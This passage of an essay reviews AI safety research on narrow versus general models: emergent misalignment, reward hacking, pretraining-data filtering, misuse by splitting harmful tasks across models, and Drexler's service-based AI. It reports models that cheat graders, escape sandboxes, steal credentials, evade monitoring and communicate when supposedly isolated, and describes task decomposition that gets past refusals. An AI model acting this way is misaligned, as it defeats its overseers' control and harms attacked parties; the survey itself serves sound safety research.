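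Another explanation is that networks learn a broad change more easily than a confined one. "Be harmful" may be a simpler rule than "be harmful only when writing code". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence for this. It also cites a study in which harmless training data, such as outdated names for birds, changed a model's apparent identity. The general model's state before fine-tuning also seems to affect the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning and used it to partly predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

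Researchers haven't settled on an explanation. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing accounts are hard to compare because they are based on different models, datasets and training methods.

If the persona explanation is right, it gives some reason to prefer models that are narrow from the start. A protein model has never learned to imitate people, so it has no malicious character to adopt. Fine-tuning it on false protein structures would presumably just make its predictions wrong. A coding assistant made from a general model still has all the characters it learned in pretraining, even if it is used only for programming.

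### Remedies that leave the problem in place

Developers have several ways to reduce emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of them and found that the bad behavior often came back when a question resembled the training data.

The first is to dilute the harmful examples with ordinary ones. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the questions came with an instruction to format every answer as a piece of text in a Python program. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered normally when asked about being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers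 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip.

A developer can also train the model on good conversations after it has learned the bad behavior. But in models trained on insecure code, even 10,000 such conversations didn't completely remove the misalignment, which came back when prompts contained cues related to code.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that presents the bad behavior as acceptable, so that the model learns to follow an instruction rather than to be malicious. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions of a similar form could still trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model being trained had written the examples itself, or when the examples included written reasoning.

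Dubiński and colleagues also went back to the control dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 had learned misaligned behavior from it after all, and the behavior appeared when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

This is a particular problem for specialized assistants, because their everyday work resembles their training data. A coding assistant trained on some bad examples might answer general questions normally, while ordinary programming requests could trigger misaligned behavior.

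### Cheating that turns into attacks

For commercial models, reinforcement learning is a more realistic source of bad examples than deliberate training on insecure code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader (usually a program) rewards the results. Models sometimes find ways to get the reward without doing the task, as the boat program did. Researchers call this reward hacking.

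In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models trained to cheat this way could go on to deceive and sabotage. Strict instructions not to cheat made this more likely, possibly because a model that cheats despite a ban also learns to disobey. Cheating with permission wouldn't teach that, and Anthropic has used such permission, known as inoculation prompting, in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues note that further training on human feedback left one model in the study misaligned in some contexts and well behaved in others.

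A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model and more training. The researchers trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader rewarded such advice. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks.

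However, the model seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to gain reward through bad behavior. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the task. A system can therefore do serious harm by pursuing a high score on a single task, even without a lasting hostile aim.

In other respects, the study supports the argument from missing abilities. The attacks took many steps and required knowledge of networks, credentials and online services. In its written reasoning, the model also focused strongly on satisfying the grader. OpenAI calls such behavior reward-seeking when a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. During training, several leading models have reasoned about what a grader would reward without special prompting. The boat program also exploited its reward, but it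 did not represent a grader and had no means of attacking one.

Less capable models may not learn to cheat as easily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for ways to do it. But these were small general models, so the result is evidence more about intelligence than generality.

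### What a model reads about AI

A developer could try to limit a model's awareness of its situation by removing text about AI from its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed such text to test whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave more like the systems described.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained the first on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out discussion of AI and text about villainous machines and other intelligent non-humans, which removed 8 to 9% of the data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

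They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to its own goals. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the question set based on articles but not those in the set based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent.

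| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Both 45% and 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that either model had learned a preference for misaligned actions. The added documents about misaligned AI also had no effect on the textbook questions. The results for filtering and for documents about aligned AI are much further from chance and hold for both sets of questions.

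All four models then went through the same further training to follow instructions and behave safely. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because safety training can more easily correct behavior that a model has already learned to represent.

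Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that many of these examples show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI system facing such a choice. They still see a use for filtering some text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching.

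The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model had no awareness of its situation, because the filtered model kept basic knowledge about AI. The tests used multiple-choice questions because the models were too small to work as agents, and the team was able to train each version only once. The added documents reduced the models' average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the approach didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

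### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares a narrow model with a general one that does the same job equally well, so the claim that narrow models are less likely to be misaligned still rests on argument. The argument is convincing for a protein model, which lacks nearly everything on the list, but weak for a model that runs a company's software.

The usual tests for misalignment wouldn't show whether narrow models are less likely to be misaligned. Their questions are about history, money, or what an AI system would do with power, so a model that knows only its own field could pass because it doesn't understand them. A fairer test would give a narrow and a general model the same programming tasks, tools, and opportunities to cheat. Researchers could then count how often each model cheated and how often it went outside the task to do so.

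GRAM could supply closely matched models for such a test if it had a module for something like knowledge of AI systems and how people train and monitor them. The existing modules cover other subjects. Researchers would also have to run a recovery test on the model without that module.

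## Misuse that combines models each judged safe

Developers usually test a model for potential misuse before releasing it. These tests cover one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. If a developer divides dangerous capabilities among narrow models and each model passes its own test, a person with access to all of them might still be able to carry out a harmful project that no single model could support.

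### Harmful projects with harmless parts

A burglar might need a ladder, a van and the dates of a family's vacation. A hardware store, a rental company and a talkative neighbor could each supply one without noticing anything wrong, because none of them knows about the other two. The store couldn't prevent this by being more careful unless it turned away everyone who wants a ladder.

The harm in a project often comes from its purpose or from how its parts fit together, and neither is visible in a single request to an AI model. A model that receives only one part has no reason to refuse, however well its developer trained it. An attacker who divides the project among models doesn't need a jailbreak, because every model can behave as its developer intended.

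*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) points out that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong commercial model will do the hard part because that part is harmless, and a weak open-weight model with little refusal training can do the easy part.

Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to do the task by itself, which is how developers have traditionally tested models. But a model can fail because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. If an attacker pairs a capable model that refuses with a weaker one that complies, each may make up for what the other lacks.

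### The experiment with 300 programming tasks

To test this, the researchers took 100 programming problems and chose three possible security flaws for each, for 300 tasks in total. To complete a task, the models had to produce a program that worked but contained the chosen flaw. An attacker might slip such a program into widely used software and exploit the flaw later.

The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable), which nearly always refused these tasks. The weak models were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, most of which nearly always complied. The researchers tested each model alone, once with the whole task and once with the task divided into parts that the same model did in turn. The second test was a control, to check whether any gain from pairing models came just from dividing the work. They then tested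 all 15 pairs of a strong and a weak model.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
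| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Alone, Opus and Sonnet completed none of the tasks, and Haiku completed at most 3%. The clearest result came from combining Llama 2 70B with Opus. Together they completed 128 of the 300 tasks (43%), while Llama alone completed at most ten.

Other pairs gained little. Llama 2 13B never scored above 4%, and Mixtral did no better with Haiku than alone. Mistral 7B and Opus had the highest score, but Mistral and Mixtral could each complete about a quarter of the tasks without help. Those two models were much less safe to begin with, so their results are weaker evidence about combining safe models.

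Jones and colleagues conclude that combinations will become more dangerous as either model improves. The results mostly fit this, since four of the five weak models did best with Opus, the most capable partner. But Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 2 13B, so a larger weak model isn't always more useful to an attacker.

GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Cybersecurity experts would have been more reliable, but there were about 12,000 outputs to check, and some of the researchers had trouble judging the code without AI help. GPT-4 probably made mistakes, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

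In another experiment, which didn't depend on GPT-4, the researchers combined two image generators to make explicit pictures and judged the results themselves, without knowing how each picture had been made. For pictures of people in unrealistic settings, neither generator alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, but the two together succeeded 30%.

Jones and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024, and the open-weight language models they used date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to what today's models would do. They also made only limited attempts to jailbreak the strong models, so an attacker at the time might have done better with a good jailbreak than with a second model. But the basic weakness remains. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents running on seven recent models refused far fewer harmful tasks, and completed more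 of them, when the tasks were divided into parts that looked harmless.

### Skills that no accessible model has

The experiment didn't test narrow models. Opus was a general model that could already write the programs, so the attacker only needed another model that would comply with the harmful part. With narrow models, an attacker would have to combine different skills, such as biology from one model and programming from another. Jones and colleagues suggest that people could misuse specialized models this way, but leave the question to future work.

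Their results do show that testing each model separately isn't enough. A developer of narrow models would also have to test combinations, including combinations with other companies' models, and repeat the tests as new models come out. This quickly becomes impractical, because ten models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, before counting groups of three or more.

However, combining models doesn't supply a skill that none of them has. If every model an attacker can use lacks detailed knowledge of virology, a coding model and a chemistry model can't provide it by working together. Kothamasu and colleagues gave 253 harmful tasks to a small open-weight model that had been modified not to refuse. It refused none of them but didn't complete any.

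This favors removing knowledge over training a model to refuse, since an attacker may be able to use a refusing model's skills through requests that look harmless. A model that never learned the subject can help much less, although it can still use information in its prompt.

Unlearning may not remove enough knowledge to prevent this kind of misuse. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) had small models answer questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and let them ask larger models only related questions that looked harmless. The small models got more answers right with this help, even when the larger model had undergone unlearning with RMU. But RMU often leaves knowledge in the weights, so this doesn't show that the same approach would work against a model trained on well-filtered data.

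People may also be able to build a missing skill from other skills. For example, someone might learn part of a specialized subject from published papers, using a model that explains difficult text well. Removing the subject from the model would still slow an attacker down, but the attacker would no longer need a model that already knew it.

### The chance of getting every capability

Dividing capabilities works best when access to one doesn't make it easier to get the others. Suppose a harmful project needs three capabilities, A, B and C, each held in a separate restricted model. Suppose also that an attacker has a 0.2 probability of getting access to each one. These numbers are only for illustration. The probability of getting all three is

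P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the three attempts are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If one general model had all three capabilities and the same protection, the probability of success would be 0.2. Dividing the capabilities therefore makes success 25 times less likely.

But the attempts may not be independent. If one company runs all three models and a single stolen password opens them all, the probability of getting all three capabilities is 0.2 × 1 × 1, or 0.2, so dividing the capabilities does not reduce the risk. The same could happen if three companies vet their users in the same way and one false identity gets past them all. Real cases probably fall in between. For example, if getting the first capability raises the chance of getting each of the others to 0.5, the probability is 0.05.

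Now suppose anyone can download a general model that supplies two of the three capabilities. The attacker only has to get the third, so the probability is 1 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.2.

| Situation | Probability of getting all three |
| --- | --- |
| Access to each is independent | 0.008 |
| Getting the first raises the chance of each of the others to 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Whoever gets one gets all | 0.2 |
| Independent access, and an open model supplies one | 0.04 |
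| An open model supplies two | 0.2 |
| An open model supplies all three | 1 |

When an open model supplies two of the capabilities, restricting the narrow models that also have them makes no difference. Better protection for the third still helps, and if it halves the attacker's chance of getting that capability, the overall probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into protecting the capability that is hardest to get elsewhere.

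An attacker's chances also rise with the number of suppliers. Suppose three developers offer each capability, and an attacker has an independent 0.2 chance of getting it from each developer. The chance of getting it from at least one of them is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. The chance of getting all three capabilities is then about 0.12, more than 14 times as high as with one supplier per capability. One company can't prevent this, however carefully it separates its own models.

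None of these figures is the probability that the project succeeds, because the attacker would still have to divide it into parts, recognize wrong answers, and combine the results. A biological weapon would also require materials and laboratory work. But an openly available general model may be able to help with planning the project and combining the results, as well as with the individual parts.

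### What openly available general models change

Open-weight general models already provide some capabilities that developers might want to restrict, and they are not far behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. A long test run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the older closed models. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests of open-weight models.

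*Open-weight models* (2026), a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a similar estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later version. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other subjects, so they don't show how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in virology. In cybersecurity, though, restricting a closed model may keep a capability scarce for less than a year.

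A model's marginal risk is the extra danger that comes from releasing it. Researchers estimate it by comparing what people could do with the new model to what they can already do with existing models and other tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

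OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might, and compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version did slightly better than the other models on some tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. They had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

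The same reasoning helps decide which capabilities are worth removing. If several open-weight models already write good software, leaving programming out of another model would do little to prevent misuse and would make the model less useful. If no open-weight model has a particular skill in virology, keeping that skill out of a new model could prevent a real increase in risk.

A developer can underestimate marginal risk by comparing models one at a time. If open-weight models already supply two of the three capabilities in the example, releasing a narrow model with the third raises the attacker's chance of getting all three from 0.2 to 1. The new model might still pass its own misuse test, because it can't carry out the project alone. Jones and colleagues make the same point about strong models that behave as intended, which can add a lot of risk when attackers combine them with other models.

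Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can say that its release changed little, even though the total change is large. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much additional harm open-weight models will make possible compared with closed models.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that in most cases it makes no sense to ask whether a model by itself is safe. Safety depends on how people use the model, which the model usually has no information about. For example, an email that tricks someone into visiting a fraudulent website may look like any other email, because the harmful part is the website, which the model has no access to. To prevent a model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from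 writing emails at all.

They apply the same argument to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They also argue that facts about pathogens are already easy to find and that the laboratory work is harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for instance, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The company that runs a closed model can also search an account's past requests for signs of misuse, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. They don't reject safety training, and they accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should always refuse to make them.

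The argument is strongest against refusals, because a model may have to decide whether to refuse after seeing only part of the project. Removing a capability doesn't depend on that judgment. It works more like a ban on everyone, including people with good reasons to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such bans are sometimes worthwhile. Many developers block all nude images, for example, but blocking all emails would be hard to justify. By the same reasoning, leaving a small area of virology out of a public model is easier to justify than leaving out programming.

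Cullen (2024) replies directly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a general rule against either is unhelpful. The value of removing a capability depends largely on how scarce it is. Removing a capability that is hard to get elsewhere makes it harder to cause harm, even if a determined attacker could still succeed. Attackers would have to find an expert, study the subject, or collect enough material to retrain a model, and some would give up or get caught.

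Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data without medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. The model was small, though, and medicine was a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Shilov and colleagues, who developed a way to confine a subject to removable parts of a network, see removal as one layer of defense among several.

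If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that dangerous facts are easy to find, removing them from a model adds little protection. Attackers might instead lack practical help, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a developer would have to remove that help to make an attack harder. Ordinary biologists also find such help useful, so losing it would hurt their work more than losing a few dangerous facts would. Glukhov and colleagues proved that limiting how much harmful information a model's answers reveal also limits how useful those answers can be to legitimate users who need closely related information.

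## When narrow services together act like one general system

People combine narrow models for ordinary work as well as for misuse. A company that wants to design an aircraft using models that each handle only one part of the job has to connect several of them. The more the connected models can do together, the more they resemble the general system their developers chose not to build. They may still be safer than that system, depending on how people connect them and what directs the work.

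### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building general ability out of separate parts, a model it calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and typically delivers a limited result using limited time and computation. A translation service takes in one text, returns another, and stops, with no goal that continues after the task.

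No fixed set of services could do everything, so Drexler includes the service of developing new ones. When no existing service can do a task, development services work out what the customer wants, build and test a system for it, and later improve that system using experience from all the copies in use. Together, the services can then take on any task, so Drexler treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Development services can also improve AI development methods, so progress could become very fast without any single system rewriting itself.

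Drexler offers narrow services as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI as one AGI agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He argues that training a system hard for one task tends to limit what else it can do. In his proposal, people rather than the services choose the aims. People can also control what information each service receives and test each one separately, even if they don't understand how it works inside.

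He also disputes the assumption that a collection of capable systems must behave like one agent with one goal. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each service has consistent preferences, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. Designers can also set services against each other, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults. This shows that a collection need not act as one agent, though it still could.

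Drexler's services have narrow tasks, but the models behind them can be broad. A good translator has to know about sports, chemistry and human motives, and Drexler expects that a service could have very broad knowledge and still only translate. *The Open Agency Model*, a later essay of his, goes further. It assigns proposing plans, judging them and carrying them out to different systems, but allows large general models to fill any or all of these roles. Drexler does think that limiting what each component knows could add to safety, but his case rests mainly on the limits of each task and the structure of the whole system.

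### Where the planning happens

Drexler discusses cancer research because an earlier paper on AI risk had imagined an AGI agent that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. In his model, nobody gives the whole task to one system. A project to develop a cancer drug might go like this:

1. A health agency decides which cancer to work on and sets a budget.
2. Several services propose research programs. Others look for flaws in them and predict what patients, doctors and regulators would object to.
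3. The agency chooses a program.
4. A management service divides the program into tasks, assigns them to specialist services, and allocates money and laboratory time.
5. The specialist services model the disease, design molecules and plan experiments.
6. Laboratories run the experiments, and other services analyze the results.
7. The management service revises the schedule and reassigns work. If no service can do a task, it orders a new one from the development services.
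8. Regulators and doctors decide whether to test the drug on patients.

Planning happens at steps 2, 4, 5 and 7. At step 5 it covers only one task, so the service that designs molecules doesn't need information about who is paying for the project or what happens if it fails. The plans at step 2 cover the whole project, but none takes effect until the agency approves it. At steps 4 and 7, the management service's plans also cover the whole project, and its decisions take effect.

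The management service is the orchestrator, and it makes the system general again. To do its job well, it has to account for what each specialist can do, judge whether a poor result comes from a bad molecule or a bad experiment, predict how people will react to a delay, and pursue the same aim for years. It may also have access to every specialist, so it can use all their capabilities even if it has few of its own.

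Drexler answers that coordinating work takes different knowledge from doing it. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, uses only a little of what its chemists know. This is a good reason to think an orchestrator could work without detailed knowledge of virology, but it is less reassuring about misalignment. The argument that narrow models are safer depends on their lacking abilities such as long-range planning and broad knowledge of the world, and a manager needs both.

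### Pressure to merge the services

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he doubts that the services will stay separate. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

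One of his reasons is that some tasks don't divide well. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and general knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so merging the services might be more efficient.

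In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to the question of why companies grow large. He notes that Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one dominant firm, which mostly didn't happen. A firm tends to do a job itself when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, buying from someone else is usually more efficient. Hanson expects the same of AI services, and he thinks Drexler's critics overestimate how easily people can build large systems without much internal structure.

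His comparison suggests which services would merge first. Designing a molecule to a written specification is easy to buy from outside. Deciding what to do after a surprising result is much harder to specify, so that work would probably stay with the orchestrator. But internal structure alone wouldn't provide the safety that Drexler wants. As Ngo notes, we could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the whole brain would still be a general agent. Drexler's services have tasks that people understand, whereas a system that learns its own division of labor may have parts that nobody can describe. Modern general models, which use one network for very different tasks, also challenge Drexler's forecast.

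Ngo also expects pressure to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

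Drexler nevertheless expects people to keep making the strategic decisions. He accepts that companies and armies will let AI systems make decisions when speed is critical, as in missile defense or financial trading. In strategy, however, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly. People can also approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses.

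This answer works better for the decision at step 3 of the cancer project than for the many smaller ones at step 7. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, estimates that human checks on the parts of a cancer project might delay a cure by hours to months. A delay of months would give the agency a strong reason to let the management service proceed without asking, and the service would then make most of the choices, even though people would still hold formal authority.

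Ngo thinks an overseer that combines other services to do arbitrary tasks could itself be dangerous, because if it had goals, it could use those services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services too. That might make each part of the management work easier to check. But if the scheduling service requests more laboratory time and the budget service rejects the request, a person or another overseer still has to settle the conflict.

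### Assembling an agent on purpose

Even if most companies kept their services separate, someone could connect them to make an agent. Suppose one service spends an hour writing a plan and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. A short program can send the results back to the first service and ask for a new plan. Each service finishes its task within a limited time, but together they can pursue a goal for years.

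Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services would make AGI easier to build, and that people will probably build it unless someone actively prevents them. He considers agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, an especially difficult problem. He also warns that connected services could behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for research on when this would happen.

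He replies that people would have little practical reason to build a self-improving AGI agent, since services could already do the same work. He also expects very capable services to exist before such agents do. People could use that time to build defenses, including AI security services that keep later agents under control.

Critics have asked why there would be any such period. If connecting a planner to a system that acts is easy, somebody might do it as soon as both exist, perhaps to gain power before others are ready. Drexler's reply is weaker here. He argues that a single self-modifying agent would be harder to build than a set of services, but a loop of existing services doesn't require such an agent.

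Such a loop still has one advantage over a single opaque agent. Its plan has to pass from one service to another, and a person or a separate system can read the plan at that point and stop it. But whoever builds the loop decides whether to include this check, and may leave it out if they are in a hurry.

### When one service holds the whole problem

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote an imaginary conversation with Drexler, which he warns may misrepresent Drexler's view. In it, Soares argues that dividing AI into separate services can go wrong in two ways. The services may "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and so be too weak to matter, or one of them may be generally intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Soares also expects that someone else's undivided system would become dangerous before people using limited services could do anything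 about it.

In the cancer project, the orchestrator is the most likely place for that general intelligence, though a service that invents new lines of research might need it too. If either had aims its developers didn't intend, having a harmless molecule designer wouldn't help much.

Drexler's argument offers an answer to the second half of the dilemma because it doesn't require the services to be weak or even trustworthy. He thinks people could get reliable answers from several highly capable systems they don't trust, provided the systems can't cooperate to deceive them. Some systems would propose answers, others would criticize those answers, and a single honest critic could expose a deception.

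Drexler lists conditions that make such cooperation harder. There should be many systems, with different training, information and roles. Each should make a single decision without seeing most of what the others do, and none should remember earlier problems. He argues that good engineering favors most of these conditions anyway. For instance, a designer would want several competing proposals and would give each system only the information its task requires.

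An orchestrator fits these conditions poorly because it has to remember earlier results, make many decisions in sequence, and see what the other services are doing. Designers may also try to keep systems apart and fail. In an August 2026 investigation, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another (summarized in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

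### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

A reader of *The Open Agency Model* raised the broader objection that a system may be misaligned even if every part is mostly aligned, because the system may reward something nobody wanted, such as getting a larger budget. Drexler's separate tests of each service wouldn't reveal this problem.

Researchers in computer security have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives a simple example. One system encrypts a message and publishes the encrypted text. Another encrypts the same message with the same key and publishes the key. Neither output reveals the message by itself, but anyone who combines them can read it.

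In more formal work, researchers divide a system's users into a secret side and a public side. Noninterference means, roughly, that nothing on the secret side affects what the public side sees. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, define a version that also covers systems with more than one possible response to the same inputs. They call a record of all a system's inputs and outputs a trace. A system with the set of possible traces Σ has generalized noninterference if

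for all σ₁ and σ₂ in Σ, there is a σ in Σ with σ|L = σ₁|L and σ|HI = σ₂|HI.

Here σ|L is everything the public side sends and receives, and σ|HI is everything the secret side sends in. Under this condition, whatever happens on the public side could have happened with any secret inputs, so an observer can't rule any of them out.

McCullough found in 1987 that connecting systems can destroy noninterference. A program in *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), which comes from work by Wittbold and Johnson, makes it possible to see how. Call the program system A. It repeats these steps:

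1. It chooses a bit x, either 0 or 1, at random and sends it to the secret side.
2. It receives a bit y from the secret side.
3. It publishes 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ.

By itself, A has generalized noninterference. An observer on the public side who sees a 1 can't tell whether y is 0 (with x = 1) or 1 (with x = 0).

Suppose the secret side is another program, system B, which holds a secret bit s. When B receives x, it returns x unchanged if s is 0 and flips it if s is 1. B also has the property, because it publishes nothing. The table shows what happens when the two systems are connected.

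| Secret bit s | A's random bit x | B's reply y | Published bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The published bit always equals the secret. The random bit x would normally hide y, but B knows x and cancels it out. A test of A alone would miss this because it treats the reply y as independent of x.

Some stronger properties survive such connections. One is separability, which Halpern and Petride take from McLean. It requires that anything the public side sees be compatible with anything the secret side might send and receive, not just with what it might send. System A fails this test even before it is connected to another system, because if x is 0 and y is 1, the published bit must be 1.

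In a separable system, the secret and public sides behave like two independent machines. If a designer connects several such systems, joining secret sides only to secret sides and public sides only to public sides, the result is two independent networks, so the combined system is also separable. But Halpern and Petride point out that few useful systems are separable.

McCullough proposed a less extreme replacement, restrictiveness, which requires that secret information not affect the system's behavior as seen from the public side. Later researchers have found other properties that still hold when systems are connected in some ways but not others. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) identifies three. When systems run side by side, two of the three are guaranteed to hold only if the systems interact solely through public actions. None of the three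 is guaranteed to hold when a designer combines two systems into one that can behave as either.

These results are about secrets, not abilities or aims, so they don't prove that safe AI services will combine into a dangerous system. But they show that testing the parts is enough only if the way people connect them preserves the tested property. The limits on Drexler's services don't always hold when the services are connected. Two services that each stop within an hour can form a loop that runs for years, and a service that only writes plans can direct one that acts. No comparable theorem guarantees that a system has no harmful aims if each of its parts has none.

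*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same gap between checking individual AI agents and ensuring that the system they form is safe. As with misuse, the agency running the cancer project would have to test the services together, with the orchestrator in place.

### General ability without a designer

The agency could at least run such tests, because it would know which services it had connected. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers a harder case, in which general ability emerges from a network that nobody designed as a whole. The paper calls this possibility patchwork AGI, where AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do. The network as a whole can do all of these tasks, even though no single agent in it can.

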